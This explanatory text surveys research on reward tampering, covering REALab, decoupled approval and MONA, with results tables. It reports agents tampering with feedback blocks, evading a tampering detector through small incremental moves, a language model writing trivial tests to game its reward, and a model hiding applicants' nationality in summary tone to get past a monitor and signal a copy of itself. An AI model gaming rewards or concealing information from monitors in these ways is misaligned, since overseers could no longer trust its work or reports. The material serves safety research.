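Most simulated environments deliver feedback through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't be used to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional environment that has no secure channel and stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks, which changes the feedback it reads. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

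In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. An ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, although it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.

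Kumar and colleagues also tested an agent that chose, at each step, the action with the highest long-term value according to the advice. It collected apples until its route passed close to a block, then picked the block up. The agent tampered when it had an immediate opportunity, but it didn't cross the room to create one.

### Approval of an action the agent doesn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to remove that remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about, so an action that corrupts the feedback gets no special credit for doing so.

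In a constructed case, the agent chooses between collecting an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, and moving a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the reading. It starts by choosing each half the time. Ordinary training gives the apple 1 and the block 10. With decoupled approval, the agent moves the block on half of all steps, whichever action it asks about, so both average readings rise by 5:

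- apple: 1 + 5 = 6
- block: 0 + 5 = 5.

The apple keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, their policy-gradient method makes the same update as it would with uncorrupted approval. The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. If tampering instead raised only the approval for moving blocks, moving the block would average 5 and the apple 1, and the agent would learn to tamper.

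A relative who rates everything more generously after a drink roughly satisfies the assumption. If the robot has persuaded the relative that television is good for people, it has corrupted only the answers about television, so the guarantee fails. The guarantee also fails if the relative gives every action the top score, because the answers then contain no information. The theory also assumes that the person can accurately judge an action's long-term consequences.

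The researchers tested their methods in the apple task, running most agents for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The return in the table is the average true reward per episode.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
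| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than an agent with secure feedback, and its return was about 7% lower. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards through a secure channel. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can learn from good advice in an environment where it can tamper, but not whether people could give such advice.

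The penalty from the detector did not reduce tampering. In episodes held out of its training data, the detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But the agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

### Planning one step at a time

Some fakes need preparation. The household robot might move a bookcase on Monday so that the camera can't see the sofa on Tuesday. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove the reward for such preparation, even if nobody notices what the robot is doing. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method changes what each action maximises:

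ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. Moving the bookcase then earns only the approval a person would give to moving a bookcase, and Tuesday's high score doesn't reinforce the move. Farquhar and colleagues proved that their agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

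They tested the idea on a grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If it blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. With illustrative step counts, an honest agent that finishes in 5 steps earns 0.95, while one that blocks the camera and takes 20 steps earns 1.80.

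Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box as intended. The MONA agent's approval scores came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to those scores, agents had to plan further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a planning horizon at which agents performed well without blocking the camera. But a designer who can't recognise the cheating would have trouble finding that horizon.

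Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate tests it never saw. The model's starting behaviour was unusual because the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

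In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA version made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and scored about as well as possible without using it.

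### What short-sighted training leaves open

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. Similarly, if an overseer waits to see how an evening turns out before approving the robot's actions, the robot could again have an incentive to fake the evening.

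MONA also doesn't prevent fakes that take only one step. In the programming test, the model could write a program that recognises the expected test cases and prints the right answers. A single flattering reply can also win undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues advised designers to make each step the largest unit they can judge accurately. If the robot's action is as broad as "arrange a pleasant evening", it can carry out the whole deception in one step.

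The restriction also rules out some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. Nor does MONA remove a tendency to cheat that a model acquired some other way. In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

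The table lists the designs with the kind of faking each addresses and its main assumption.

| Design | Faking it addresses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| History-based reward | Misleading observations | The reward function can recognise honest work from the whole record |
| Belief-based reward | Misleading observations | The agent's beliefs cover what matters, and the reward function reads them correctly |
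| Stationary reward function | Planned corruption of future ratings | The agent ignores how later training will change its behaviour |
| Dynamic reward function with Bayesian learning | Planned corruption of future ratings | The agent has the right model of how ratings depend on preferences |
| Counterfactual reward function | Steering what the reward model learns | The agent can predict what people would have said under a default policy that yields useful ratings |
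| Decoupled approval | Tampering with the feedback channel | Tampering adds the same amount to every answer in a given state |
| MONA | Fakes that need several steps | The overseer judges each step well without using its outcome |
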